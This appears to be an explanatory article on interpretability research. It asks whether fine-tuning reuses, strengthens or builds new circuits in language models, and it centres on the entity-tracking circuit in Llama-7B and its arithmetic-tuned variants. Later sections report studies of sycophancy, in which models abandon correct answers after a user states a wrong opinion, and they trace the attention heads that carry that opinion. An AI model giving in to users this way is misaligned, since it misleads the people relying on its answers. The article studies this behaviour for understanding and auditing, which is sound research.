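# Amplification of weak pretrained circuits: between reusing a mechanism and building a new one

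## What do reuse, amplification and construction mean for a fine-tuned model?

A large language model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Developers then usually train it further on a smaller amount of more specific material. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before it is called the base model.

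Fine-tuning can improve a model even at tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama-7B on short texts that place seven objects in seven boxes and then ask what one of the boxes holds. The base model answered 66% of the questions correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82%. The arithmetic training may have taught the model a new procedure for keeping track of objects, or it may have improved one that the base model already had. Both explanations fit the test scores, so researchers compare the computation inside the model before and after training.

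Three outcomes are possible:

- **Reuse:** the fine-tuned model does the task with the base model's mechanism, essentially unchanged.
- **Amplification:** the fine-tuned model does the task with a mechanism that was present but weaker in the base model.
- **Construction:** the fine-tuned model does the task with a mechanism that the base model lacked.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), which a stack of layers then updates. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream.

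Every layer adds to the residual stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as:

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the components added. This lets researchers ask what a single component contributed. The model's last step turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

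An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key weights determine how much attention each earlier position gets, and its value and output weights determine what the head copies from there and writes into the residual stream. Training can therefore improve a head by making it attend to the right positions more reliably or by making it write a stronger signal. An MLP transforms the information already present at each position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in these layers.

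### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron (a single unit of an MLP) in the next layer then responds to the combination of the two words and raises the probability of "Prize".

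Activation patching would uncover this circuit as follows. The researcher runs the model on two random words and saves what each component puts out. Then the researcher runs it on "Nobel Peace", but overwrites the output of one component, say the head, with its saved output from the other run. If "Prize" becomes less likely, the head was necessary. The size of the change is the component's effect:

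effect = score in the normal run − score in the patched run

The score can be the probability of the right answer or any similar number. Researchers usually measure a component's strength by effects of this kind, and when they call a mechanism weak in the base model, they generally mean that its effects are small.

When the researcher patches in the other direction, running the model on the random words and pasting in outputs from the "Nobel Peace" run one at a time, only the neuron brings "Prize" back. The head's output alone isn't enough because it supplies just half of what the neuron needs. So a component can be necessary without being sufficient, and a study that patches in only one direction may miss part of the circuit.

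Path patching replaces only what one component passes to another, so it tests a single connection. Testing every connection in a large model this way is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients, and researchers often use it to compare whole circuits before and after training.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, so it does not need a second prompt. The measured effect can understate what the component normally does, because it includes only what the model cannot compensate for. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablated component appeared less than a third as important as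 it really was.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they check it by ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

faithfulness = performance of the circuit alone ÷ performance of the full model

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its circuit alone answers 72, the circuit's faithfulness is 90%. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits usually account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, with the rest spread over redundant pathways.

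Faithfulness is the ratio of a circuit's performance to the whole model's, so a circuit can score highly even if the model does the task badly. If a model gets 10 questions out of 100 right and its circuit gets 9 right, the circuit is 90% faithful. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that circuits in their base model scored above 77% for faithfulness on five kinds of mathematics problem that the model did badly. A faithful circuit in a base model therefore shows where the model's existing performance comes from, but not that the model has a good mechanism for the task.

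### The main kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to produce the answers in a set of examples. Preference optimisation makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form that needs no separate model to score the answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources any of these methods needs, because the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only small matrices added to them.

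Developers often apply several fine-tuning methods in a row. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies one such sequence, Tulu-3, which takes a Llama-3.1 base model through SFT, then DPO, then RL.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that equating SFT with imitation and RL with discovery is too coarse. SFT examples written by people or a stronger model can contain behaviour that the base model would practically never have produced, while RL with a strong penalty mostly increases the frequency of answers that the base model already gave occasionally. They propose the term elicitation for training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely, and creation for training that extends what the model can reach with a realistic amount of sampling and search.

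Li and Liu's distinction concerns outputs, while reuse, amplification and construction concern the mechanism that produces them, so the two classifications can differ. A base model might occasionally reach an answer by luck or by a crude shortcut, and training might then build a proper mechanism for it. This would be elicitation by Li and Liu's test, but construction in terms of mechanism.

### Telling the three outcomes apart

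Suppose the invented model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" 30% of the time before fine-tuning and 95% after. If the same head now copies "Nobel" forward more strongly, and the neuron responds as before, training has amplified the circuit. If the base model had no head that carried "Nobel" forward, and training produced one, this is construction. Many researchers expect amplification. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) starts from findings that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits, and proposes a training method that strengthens only the circuits for a chosen task.

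In reuse, a fine-tuned model's score can rise even though the mechanism itself is unchanged. The model may have learned to state its answer in the expected form. Or the mechanism may have been dormant, meaning that it worked at or near full strength on some inputs but the test inputs did not trigger it.

Testing only in chat format can make a dormant mechanism look like one that fine-tuning created. Gupta and colleagues studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then switch to a wrong option when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". When they compared base and fine-tuned models in chat format, fine-tuning seemed to add this tendency in four of six models. But most of the base models could hardly answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the increase vanished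 or reversed in three of the four.

The answer matters for auditing, which here means checking a base model for what later training may bring out. An auditor can hope to find a mechanism in advance if fine-tuning mostly strengthens or triggers what is already there, but not if training constructs it. Prakash and colleagues concluded from their own case that careful work on base models would reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour. But it may take very little training to bring out an existing mechanism. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading remark. In chat format, it then gave in to such remarks at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Auditing the starting weights also has limits. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) used the circuits of a fully fine-tuned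 Mistral-7B as a reference and found that methods which analyse only the starting model fail to predict how the mechanisms shift.

### Four ways in which a mechanism can change

Everything so far assumes that one can tell when two mechanisms are the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "same" has several meanings, and that two circuits may do the same thing even if they are in different places or their parts interact differently. He is concerned with separately trained models, where the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is easier because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The third head of layer 21 in one model therefore corresponds to the third head of layer 21 in the other, though the two may not do the same job.

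A mechanism can change in its components, the connections between them, the strength of their effects, and the function they perform. In the "Nobel Peace" model, a different head might take over the copying. The old head might also feed a different neuron, copy the same word more strongly, or begin to copy something else. In real models, one of these changes can occur without the others.

A model can keep performing the same function while the components that perform it change. Induction heads, for example, help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they help the model predict "B". Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked these heads through the pretraining of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Of the heads that qualified either when the circuit first formed or at the end of pretraining, only about a third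 qualified at both points. This somewhat overstates the turnover, since some heads that no longer qualified still mattered when Xu ablated them. Pretraining is also far longer than most fine-tuning. Still, finding different heads does not prove that the model uses a different procedure.

Components can also stay the same while their function changes. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that many heads begin as induction heads and gradually turn into function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If fine-tuning did this to a base model's heads, someone comparing head indices would conclude that the model had reused a mechanism, when it had acquired one it previously lacked.

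Connections can change more than components during fine-tuning. In the mathematics tasks of Wang and colleagues, the circuit's connections changed at two to three times the rate of its components. A list of connections does not show which components dominate, so strength has to be measured separately. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured both before and after a drastic kind of further training, which turned next-token predictors into models that fill in masked text. For one pair of models and the task of completing a year with a later one, the overlap was 0.29 for the top 1,000 connections and 0.52 for the 100 most influential components. For the task of working out who received an object, the overlap was higher for connections (0.19) than for components (0.11). The first task therefore looks slightly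 better preserved than the second when measured by connections, and much better preserved when measured by components.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer connections. In the median case, every connection that remained afterwards was already part of a circuit of important connections in the original model. The paper warns that even this overlap cannot show that the computation is unchanged, because the weights on those connections have changed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, calling the comparison of individual circuits ill-defined and proposing to compare whole sets of possible implementations instead.

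A claim that a fine-tuned model uses the "same circuit" as its base model may rest on only one kind of evidence. A common test ablates everything in the fine-tuned model except the heads from the base model's circuit, then reports the faithfulness. High faithfulness shows that those heads still suffice for most of the performance. But the heads run with their new weights, so their effects may have doubled and their function may have shifted without lowering the score. To establish amplification, a study has to show that largely the same components perform the same function with larger effects, and it must state the cutoff above which it counts the weaker version as present. Prakash and colleagues used separate experiments for the components, their function and the source of the improvement.

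## What did fine-tuning do to the entity-tracking circuit?

The box experiment by Prakash and colleagues is the standard example of amplification. They examined Llama-7B, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so judging how far the result applies to current models depends partly on later work.

### The task and the four models

Entity tracking means keeping track of what a text has said about the things in it. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster built the original box test, in which the text may also add, remove or move objects before the question. Prakash and colleagues used the simplest version, in which nothing moves. A shortened example would be:

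*The coin is in Box R, the apple is in Box G, the lamp is in Box T, … Box G contains the*

The correct next word is "apple". The descriptions put the object before the label, while the question puts the label first, so a model can't answer by finding the longest matching stretch of text and copying whatever followed it. Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

The study compared the base model, which scored 66%, with three fine-tuned versions:

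- Vicuna-7B, which its developers fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, scored 67%.
- Goat-7B, which its developers fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, scored 82%.
- FLoat-7B, which Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned on the same arithmetic without LoRA, also scored 82%.

Vicuna's result shows that further training alone does not improve performance on the box task. Prakash and colleagues note that models trained on other structured data, such as code, also track entities better, but they do not explain why training on arithmetic has this effect.

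### One prompt through the circuit

To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching with values from a scrambled text and worked backwards from the answer. They first identified the heads that directly affect the output, then in each later round found the heads that feed those already identified. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, 72 heads remained, in four groups.

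In the example above, the groups work in this order:

1. The Structure Readers (5 heads) act at the first "G", in the description. They attend mainly to the words of their own segment, "the apple is in Box G".
2. The Position Detectors (20 heads) act at the second "G", in the question. They look back to the first "G" and pick up where its segment stands in the list, which is second.
3. The Position Transmitters (7 heads) act at the final "the". They attend to the "G" in the question and bring the position to the end of the text.
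4. The Value Fetchers (40 heads) also act at the final "the", mostly in later layers. The position they receive determines where they look, so they attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

Most of the circuit locates the object, and only the last group handles the object itself. The total of 72 counts a head once for each position where it acts. Head 23 of layer 11, for example, belongs to three of the groups. Prakash and colleagues count 55,296 possible combinations of head and token position, so the circuit is a tiny part of the model.

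With every other head ablated, the 72 heads still scored 66%, the same as the whole model. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. The study left the MLPs intact because it examined how information moves between tokens.

### The same heads, and about a hundred more

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads inside the fine-tuned models, with those models' own weights. They also searched Goat and FLoat afresh and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. Finally, they tried each of the three circuits in all four models:

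| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B's 72 heads only | Goat's 175 heads only | FLoat's 175 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% | 70% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% | 82% |

The best evidence for amplification is in the third column. The base model's heads score 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, which is more than the entire base model achieves, so the old circuit still works after training and works better than before.

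Improvement in the original circuit does not explain the whole gain from fine-tuning. Goat gained 16 percentage points over Llama-7B. About seven of these appear with the original heads alone, and the other nine need additional heads. For FLoat the split is six and ten. These splits are rough, because heads can compensate for one another and ablation effects aren't additive. Some of the gain that appears with the original heads may also come from the MLPs, which fine-tuning could change in FLoat and which no test removed.

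The fine-tuned circuits roughly contain the base circuit. Goat's circuit and FLoat's circuit each keep 54 of the base circuit's 72 heads in the same group. Most of the missing heads are Value Fetchers, of which 27 out of 40 recur. The base circuit's most influential heads mostly stayed influential.

The growth from 72 heads to 175 is harder to interpret. Path patching ranks heads but does not determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 candidates in Llama-7B and 200 in each of the arithmetic models, then removed the weak ones. They might have found a larger circuit in Llama-7B if they had started with 200 there too.

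The first row of the table supports this suspicion. With its weights unchanged, Llama-7B scores 77% when only the heads on Goat's list are active, 11 points more than with its own circuit or as a whole model. Many of the heads that Goat's training seems to have added must therefore have been useful in Llama-7B already. Goat's list even beats the base model's list by more in Llama-7B (11 points) than in Goat itself (8 points). Prakash and colleagues suspect that the whole model scores lower because it includes negative heads, which make the correct answer less likely.

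FLoat's list, by contrast, beats the base model's list by 10 points in FLoat and by 3 in Llama-7B, where the difference is within the margin of error for 500 questions. Training appears to have made the additional heads more useful in FLoat.

Llama-7B was also well above chance before fine-tuning. Its score of 66% covers about 60% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and the fine-tuned score of 82% covers about 79%. The study therefore shows improvement in a mechanism that already worked fairly well, and it can't show whether fine-tuning does the same to a mechanism so weak that the base model barely performs the task.

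### What information the heads carry

The account of the circuit depends on the claim that the middle groups pass on a position, not the label or the object. Prakash and colleagues tested this claim with desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which Davies and others introduced in 2023. DCM replaces the outputs of some heads with outputs from a second text. The researchers choose that text so that each kind of information would lead to a different answer.

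In the example above, the normal answer is "apple". The three tests would work like this:

- **Object:** the answer to the second text is "cup". If the overwritten heads carry the object, the model now answers "cup", although its own text doesn't mention one.
- **Label:** the second text asks about Box R. If the heads carry the label, the model answers "coin", the object in Box R.
- **Position:** the second text asks about the third box in its list. If the heads carry the position, the model answers "lamp", the third object in its own list.

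Trying every combination of heads would take far too long. DCM instead learns an on-off switch for each head by minimising

loss = −(score of the predicted answer) + λ × (number of heads overwritten)

where λ, here 0.01, sets the price of each extra head. The result is a small set of heads that together move the answer to the predicted one.

In Llama-7B, all 40 Value Fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried the position. The Structure Readers responded to none of the tests, and their name is based only on where they attend.

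The researchers then overwrote the same heads in the fine-tuned models, and each group still carried the same kind of information. The Value Fetchers did so more reliably than in the base model, with an improvement of 20% in Goat. Compared with the base model, the two position groups performed about as well in Vicuna and Goat, and better in FLoat. These results are good evidence that the old heads kept their function.

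But position explains only part of the behaviour. In further tests of the Position Transmitters, Prakash and colleagues altered the second text in ways that should not matter, such as leaving out the commas or adding a sentence at the start. In 34–38% of cases, well above chance, the model then gave the answer that the positional account predicts. When they put an extra box description at the start, the figure fell to 25%, which suggests that the model counts box descriptions from the beginning of the text.

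### Copying activations from one model to another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP). Ordinary activation patching copies activations within one model, from its run on one text to its run on another, while CMAP copies them between two models reading the same text. They gave Llama-7B and Goat the same question and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in Goat. If Llama-7B then answered better, the copied outputs contained something its own lacked.

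Llama-7B matched each arithmetic model's score when given the outputs of that model's Value Fetchers. The Position Transmitters' outputs also improved its score substantially. Two models may encode the same information in incompatible ways, so the success of this transfer is evidence that fine-tuning left the internal format largely intact.

We cannot tell from CMAP whether the improvement came from the old heads becoming stronger or from the additional heads, because Prakash and colleagues chose which heads to copy from the larger circuits of the fine-tuned models. For Goat, they copied 56 Value Fetchers. Goat's circuit contains 68 Value Fetchers, and only 27 of those are also Value Fetchers in the base circuit. Copying just those 27 would have distinguished the two explanations, but they do not report such a test. They speculate that both contributed.

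The Value Fetchers recover the whole gain, which is also unsurprising because they come last in the circuit and write the object into the output. Copying their output is therefore close to copying the answer. That output may have improved only because they received clearer position information.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this general weakness of activation patching by copying a component's weights instead of its output. If the new weights improve an otherwise unchanged base model, training changed that component itself. For instruction following, they traced the source of the signal to components in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and routed it. The same experiment on the box task could show whether training changed the Value Fetchers or something before them.

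A patching result also depends on which part of the activation researchers copy. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which studied a different task, the base model scored 36.3%. Copying in the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that encodes values as periodic patterns barely changed the score, to 37.3%. Copying in a few directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. So an improvement may come from outside the representation that researchers regard as the mechanism.

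### Do the added heads do the same job?

Prakash and colleagues have an answer to the objection about added heads, because they also applied DCM to the 175-head circuits. They found that the Value Fetchers carry the object and the two position groups carry the position, just as in Llama-7B. On this view, fine-tuning assigned more heads to an existing procedure without changing it.

The reply is convincing for the heads that DCM identified, but these make up a smaller share of the circuit after fine-tuning. DCM assigned a function to 59 of the 72 heads (82%) in Llama-7B, but to only 89 of 175 in Goat and 95 of 175 in FLoat, slightly more than half. The Structure Readers grew the most in relative terms, from 5 heads to 39 in Goat and 38 in FLoat. Their function is unknown in all the models. DCM favours small sets, so a head it leaves out may do the same thing as one it keeps. Even so, the tests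 do not fully support the claim that the additional components do exactly the same thing.

Some heads may also have changed roles. Thirteen of the base model's Value Fetchers are not in Goat's Value Fetcher group, and five of those thirteen are in its Position Transmitter group. Both groups act at the last token, so the search may just have sorted these heads differently.

The 175 heads also don't include everything that takes part. When the researchers removed all the Value Fetchers they had found from the whole model, Llama-7B's accuracy fell to 19%, but Goat's was still 41% and FLoat's 51%. Other heads in the arithmetic models can evidently fetch the object, either all the time or only as backups.

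*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a parallel in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, after fine-tuning on a task that requires working out who received an object. The model improved partly because old components became stronger and partly because new ones replicated the existing mechanism. By contrast, the mathematics circuits that Wang and colleagues studied changed mainly in their connections.

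The word "enhances" in the title of the 2024 paper is therefore accurate if a mechanism is a procedure, because the models find a position and use it to fetch an object both before and after training. It is only partly accurate if a mechanism is a particular set of heads, because the original heads account for less than half of the improvement. Llama-7B reaches 77% with Goat's heads, so some of the gain may also have come from reducing interference by other heads.

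### The circuit in newer models

Later studies have found similar circuits in other models but have not repeated the comparison before and after arithmetic training. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They used a fuller version of Kim and Schuster's task, in which the text describes objects being added to boxes, removed or moved.

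For an added object, as in "Put the watch into Box 1", both models use the same four steps as for the initial descriptions, but partly different heads. The Value Fetchers and Position Transmitters overlap considerably between the two circuits, while the two earlier groups hardly do. Yet when Tang and colleagues exchanged the circuits' Structure Readers in CodeLlama, the exchanged heads still performed most of their function. So different heads can perform the same function even within one model, which makes the similar claim about fine-tuned models more plausible.

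The models handle removal differently, and badly, by attaching a kind of "removed" tag to the object regardless of which box the text names. If a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly leaves the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases. Tang and colleagues found signs of the same suppression in Llama-2-13B, the model that was trained further on code to make CodeLlama-13B, so the code training probably did not create it.

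Much larger models also seem to use positions. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, mainly using Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They replaced the activations at the last token with those from a second story. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model gave an answer that was correct for neither story, the drink in its own story that was in the same position as the second story's answer. From layer 56 onwards, it gave the second story's answer. The model evidently represents a position first and retrieves the word afterwards, as the Position Transmitters and Value Fetchers do in Llama-7B. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But all three models were instruction-tuned, and a position is easy to represent when there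 are only two items to choose from.

### Three ways to retrieve the same object

With longer lists, the positional account breaks down. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 items. Suppose that a text says who plays which instrument, and then asks who plays the drum. The models combine three ways of finding the name:

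- The positional mechanism works out that the drum is in, say, the fifth statement, and fetches the name from the fifth statement.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the statement that contains "drum" and fetches the word bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the name itself.

The pointer is necessary because a token in these models can draw only on earlier text. In "Leo plays the drum", "Leo" comes before "drum", so the model can't store "drum" at the position of "Leo" for a later search to find.

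Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the last token's activations with those from a second text, chosen so that each mechanism pointed to a different answer. In Gemma-2-2B, position determined most answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% in the middle. Many of the remaining answers fell near the position the patch indicated, as though the position signal were imprecise there. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Exact position alone reached 0.44, worse than assigning equal probability to every item (0.50).

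Several papers from 2026 suggest that position identifies items less reliably in the middle of a list. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) finds that the positional account describes Gemma-2-2B-Instruct well at the ends of the list and poorly in between. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) finds that an item's place in the list helps predict errors in seven models, and that overlap between the items' internal representations adds almost nothing to the prediction. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that the internal addresses models use for facts are closer together in the middle of a list, which would explain why models confuse neighbouring items there.

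The 2024 study's sentences put the object before the label, the arrangement in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the reflexive mechanism supplement position. The study's three DCM tests would probably have missed such a mechanism. In the object test, the second text's answer is a word that does not appear in the model's own text, so a pointer to it would have nothing to retrieve. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this kind of test, the patched pointer did not make the model produce the absent word. Llama-7B may therefore have used pointers alongside positions, and arithmetic training may have changed the balance between them without DCM detecting it.

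### Training can change which mechanism dominates

The balance varies a good deal between models. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured it in 22 instruction-tuned models from eight families. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that use rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order, uniformly in every layer, as Llama-7B does. In the nine models that vary the encoding between layers, including Gemma-3 and Gemma-4, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma-4.

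To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared small base models that differed only in architecture. Limiting position encoding to layers that attend only to nearby text roughly halved the weight of the positional mechanism relative to the other two. Pretraining can leave a base model with several mechanisms of unequal strength, and the model's architecture influences which is strongest.

Further training can then change which mechanism a model mainly uses. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer from scratch on a text task that linked colours, shapes and item names. The model relied almost exclusively on position. Its accuracy was perfect with up to eight objects, the most it had seen in training, but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. They then trained it on the same task with pictures in place of the descriptions, and finally on a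 mixture of pictures and text. Afterwards it mainly matched content, even in pure text, and scored 69.5% on the longer lists.

The extra training included no lists of more than eight objects, but pictures turn into many tokens, so the model had seen longer inputs. To check whether longer inputs alone explained the gain, Buzeta and colleagues padded the text with meaningless tokens. Accuracy on longer lists rose only to 57.5%, and the model still relied mostly on position.

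They also compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen text models with the versions that can process images. Matching by content was stronger than matching by position in all the text models, and the ratio between the two was higher in the image versions. It rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. The text and image versions differ in more than their exposure to images, so this comparison isolates the effect of images less well than the experiment with the small transformer.

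In Qwen, fine-tuning seems to have amplified one mechanism at the expense of another. In the small transformer, it came closer to building a new one, since the text-only version showed hardly any matching by content. The new circuits took two forms, one using colour as the retrieval key and the other using shape. Which form appeared depended on the image encoder and the random starting weights.

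## Which other mechanisms are weak in the base model and stronger after training?

Entity tracking is only one task, and Llama-7B was already fairly good at it before fine-tuning. In 2026 researchers followed four other mechanisms through training. These make a model agree with a user's mistake, follow misleading hints, learn labels from examples in the prompt, or prefer the prompt to memorised facts. In each case, the heads that matter before training still do much of the work afterwards. But a mechanism can contribute little to a base model's answers for different reasons:

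- **Weak:** it runs, but its effects are small even on inputs that suit it.
- **Dormant:** it works well on some inputs, but not on the ones tested.
- **Masked:** it runs at a useful strength, but a competing mechanism pushes the output the other way.

Amplification means that training strengthens a weak mechanism. A dormant mechanism only needs a trigger, and a masked one can take over once its competitor weakens. Those two cases are reuse, not amplification, even if the behaviour looks new.

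### Opinion heads that start with small effects

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines why models give in to a user's mistake. It studies three instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once a user disagreed.

Each question had a plain version and two altered versions. The first altered version added an opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The second contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved from, say, D to B. The model's answer changed to B in both. Comparing them therefore separates heads that handle the opinion, which matter only in the first, from heads that handle answers in general, which matter in both.

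In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few heads in the layers up to 16 carry the user's opinion, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve the answer, whether right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain version, the share of answers that followed the user fell from 100% to 13.5%. The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option, not the option itself. Their output had little effect when the researchers pasted it into an unrelated question, where such a pointer would refer to nothing.

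Chen and colleagues then measured the same heads in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Their measure was

effect = (preference after patching − preference in the altered version) ÷ (preference in the plain version − preference in the altered version)

where "preference" means how strongly the model favours its original answer over the new one. An effect of 1 means that patching this one head fully restores the original preference.

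The ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The answer-retrieval heads hardly differed, averaging 0.118 in the tuned model and 0.117 in the base model. Plotting every head's effect in the tuned model against its effect in the base model gave a slope of 1.33 for the early opinion heads and 1.01 for the late answer-retrieval heads, where 1 would mean no change. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads were the same in both models.

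This is the clearest case of a weak mechanism becoming stronger. The late heads act as a control, because they would probably have changed too if the tuned model responded more to patching in general. But the doubling is probably an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues picked the ten heads for their strength in the tuned model, and heads picked for a high score in one model tend to score lower in another. The slope of 1.33 is based on all the early heads and suggests a smaller increase, although noise in the base model's scores would lower the slope.

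The prompts also differed in format, with plain text for the base model and chat format for the tuned model. For both, the opinion was reduced to a bare "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are.

The measure gives each head's share of the shift that an opinion causes, not the size of that shift. The comparison also used only questions on which both models gave in, so the result does not show that tuning made the model more sycophantic. Using their own set of misleading remarks, Gupta and colleagues found that in plain text the Llama-3.1-8B base model gave in on 75% of the questions that both models could answer, while the instruction-tuned model gave in on 58%. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that tuning can concentrate an influence in certain heads while the behaviour becomes less common.

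Other inherited heads do not get stronger after training. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that represent the task a prompt sets. In the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the base and instruction-tuned models largely share these heads, and the heads have comparable effects in both, so this is a case of reuse.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model with the same architecture, decide whether to block PowerShell commands. Foundation-Sec concentrates the decision in fewer late attention heads, but patching its strongest route reversed only 18 of 74 decisions, compared with about 25 of 74 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

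### The same 189 heads with a larger signal

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model might see sentences about animals followed by "foo" and sentences about food followed by "bar", and then have to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how the Qwen3-4B base model does this:

1. Writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (animals or food) to the label that follows it.
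2. At the end of the prompt, reader heads look for labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them towards the output.
3. Brake heads push against the label that appeared most recently, which would otherwise have too much influence.

Another signal, which Gao and Gao call the gate, indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

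They measured the model's preference for the correct label in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the labels are real words such as "animal" and "food", the preference has two sources, the examples and the meanings of the words. Gao and Gao separated them by running each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with the labels swapped:

R = (preference with natural labels + preference with swapped labels) ÷ 2

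P = (preference with natural labels − preference with swapped labels) ÷ 2

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meanings. Subtracting P from R gives the preference with swapped labels.

| Qwen3-4B | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| R (follows the examples) | 2.87 | 7.30 |
| P (follows the meanings) | 2.52 | 6.75 |
| R − P (swapped labels) | 0.35 | 0.55 |

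Both parts grew by a factor of about 2.5. To test whether the old circuit produced the larger signal, Gao and Gao kept the 189 heads they had identified in the base model intact in the tuned model. At the end of the prompt, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with those heads' outputs on a different prompt. This preserved 79% of R (confidence interval about 58% to 98%). Keeping a random set of 189 heads instead preserved none of it.

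That 79% is about 5.8 nats, twice what the whole base model produced. The base model's entity-tracking heads showed the same pattern inside the fine-tuned models.

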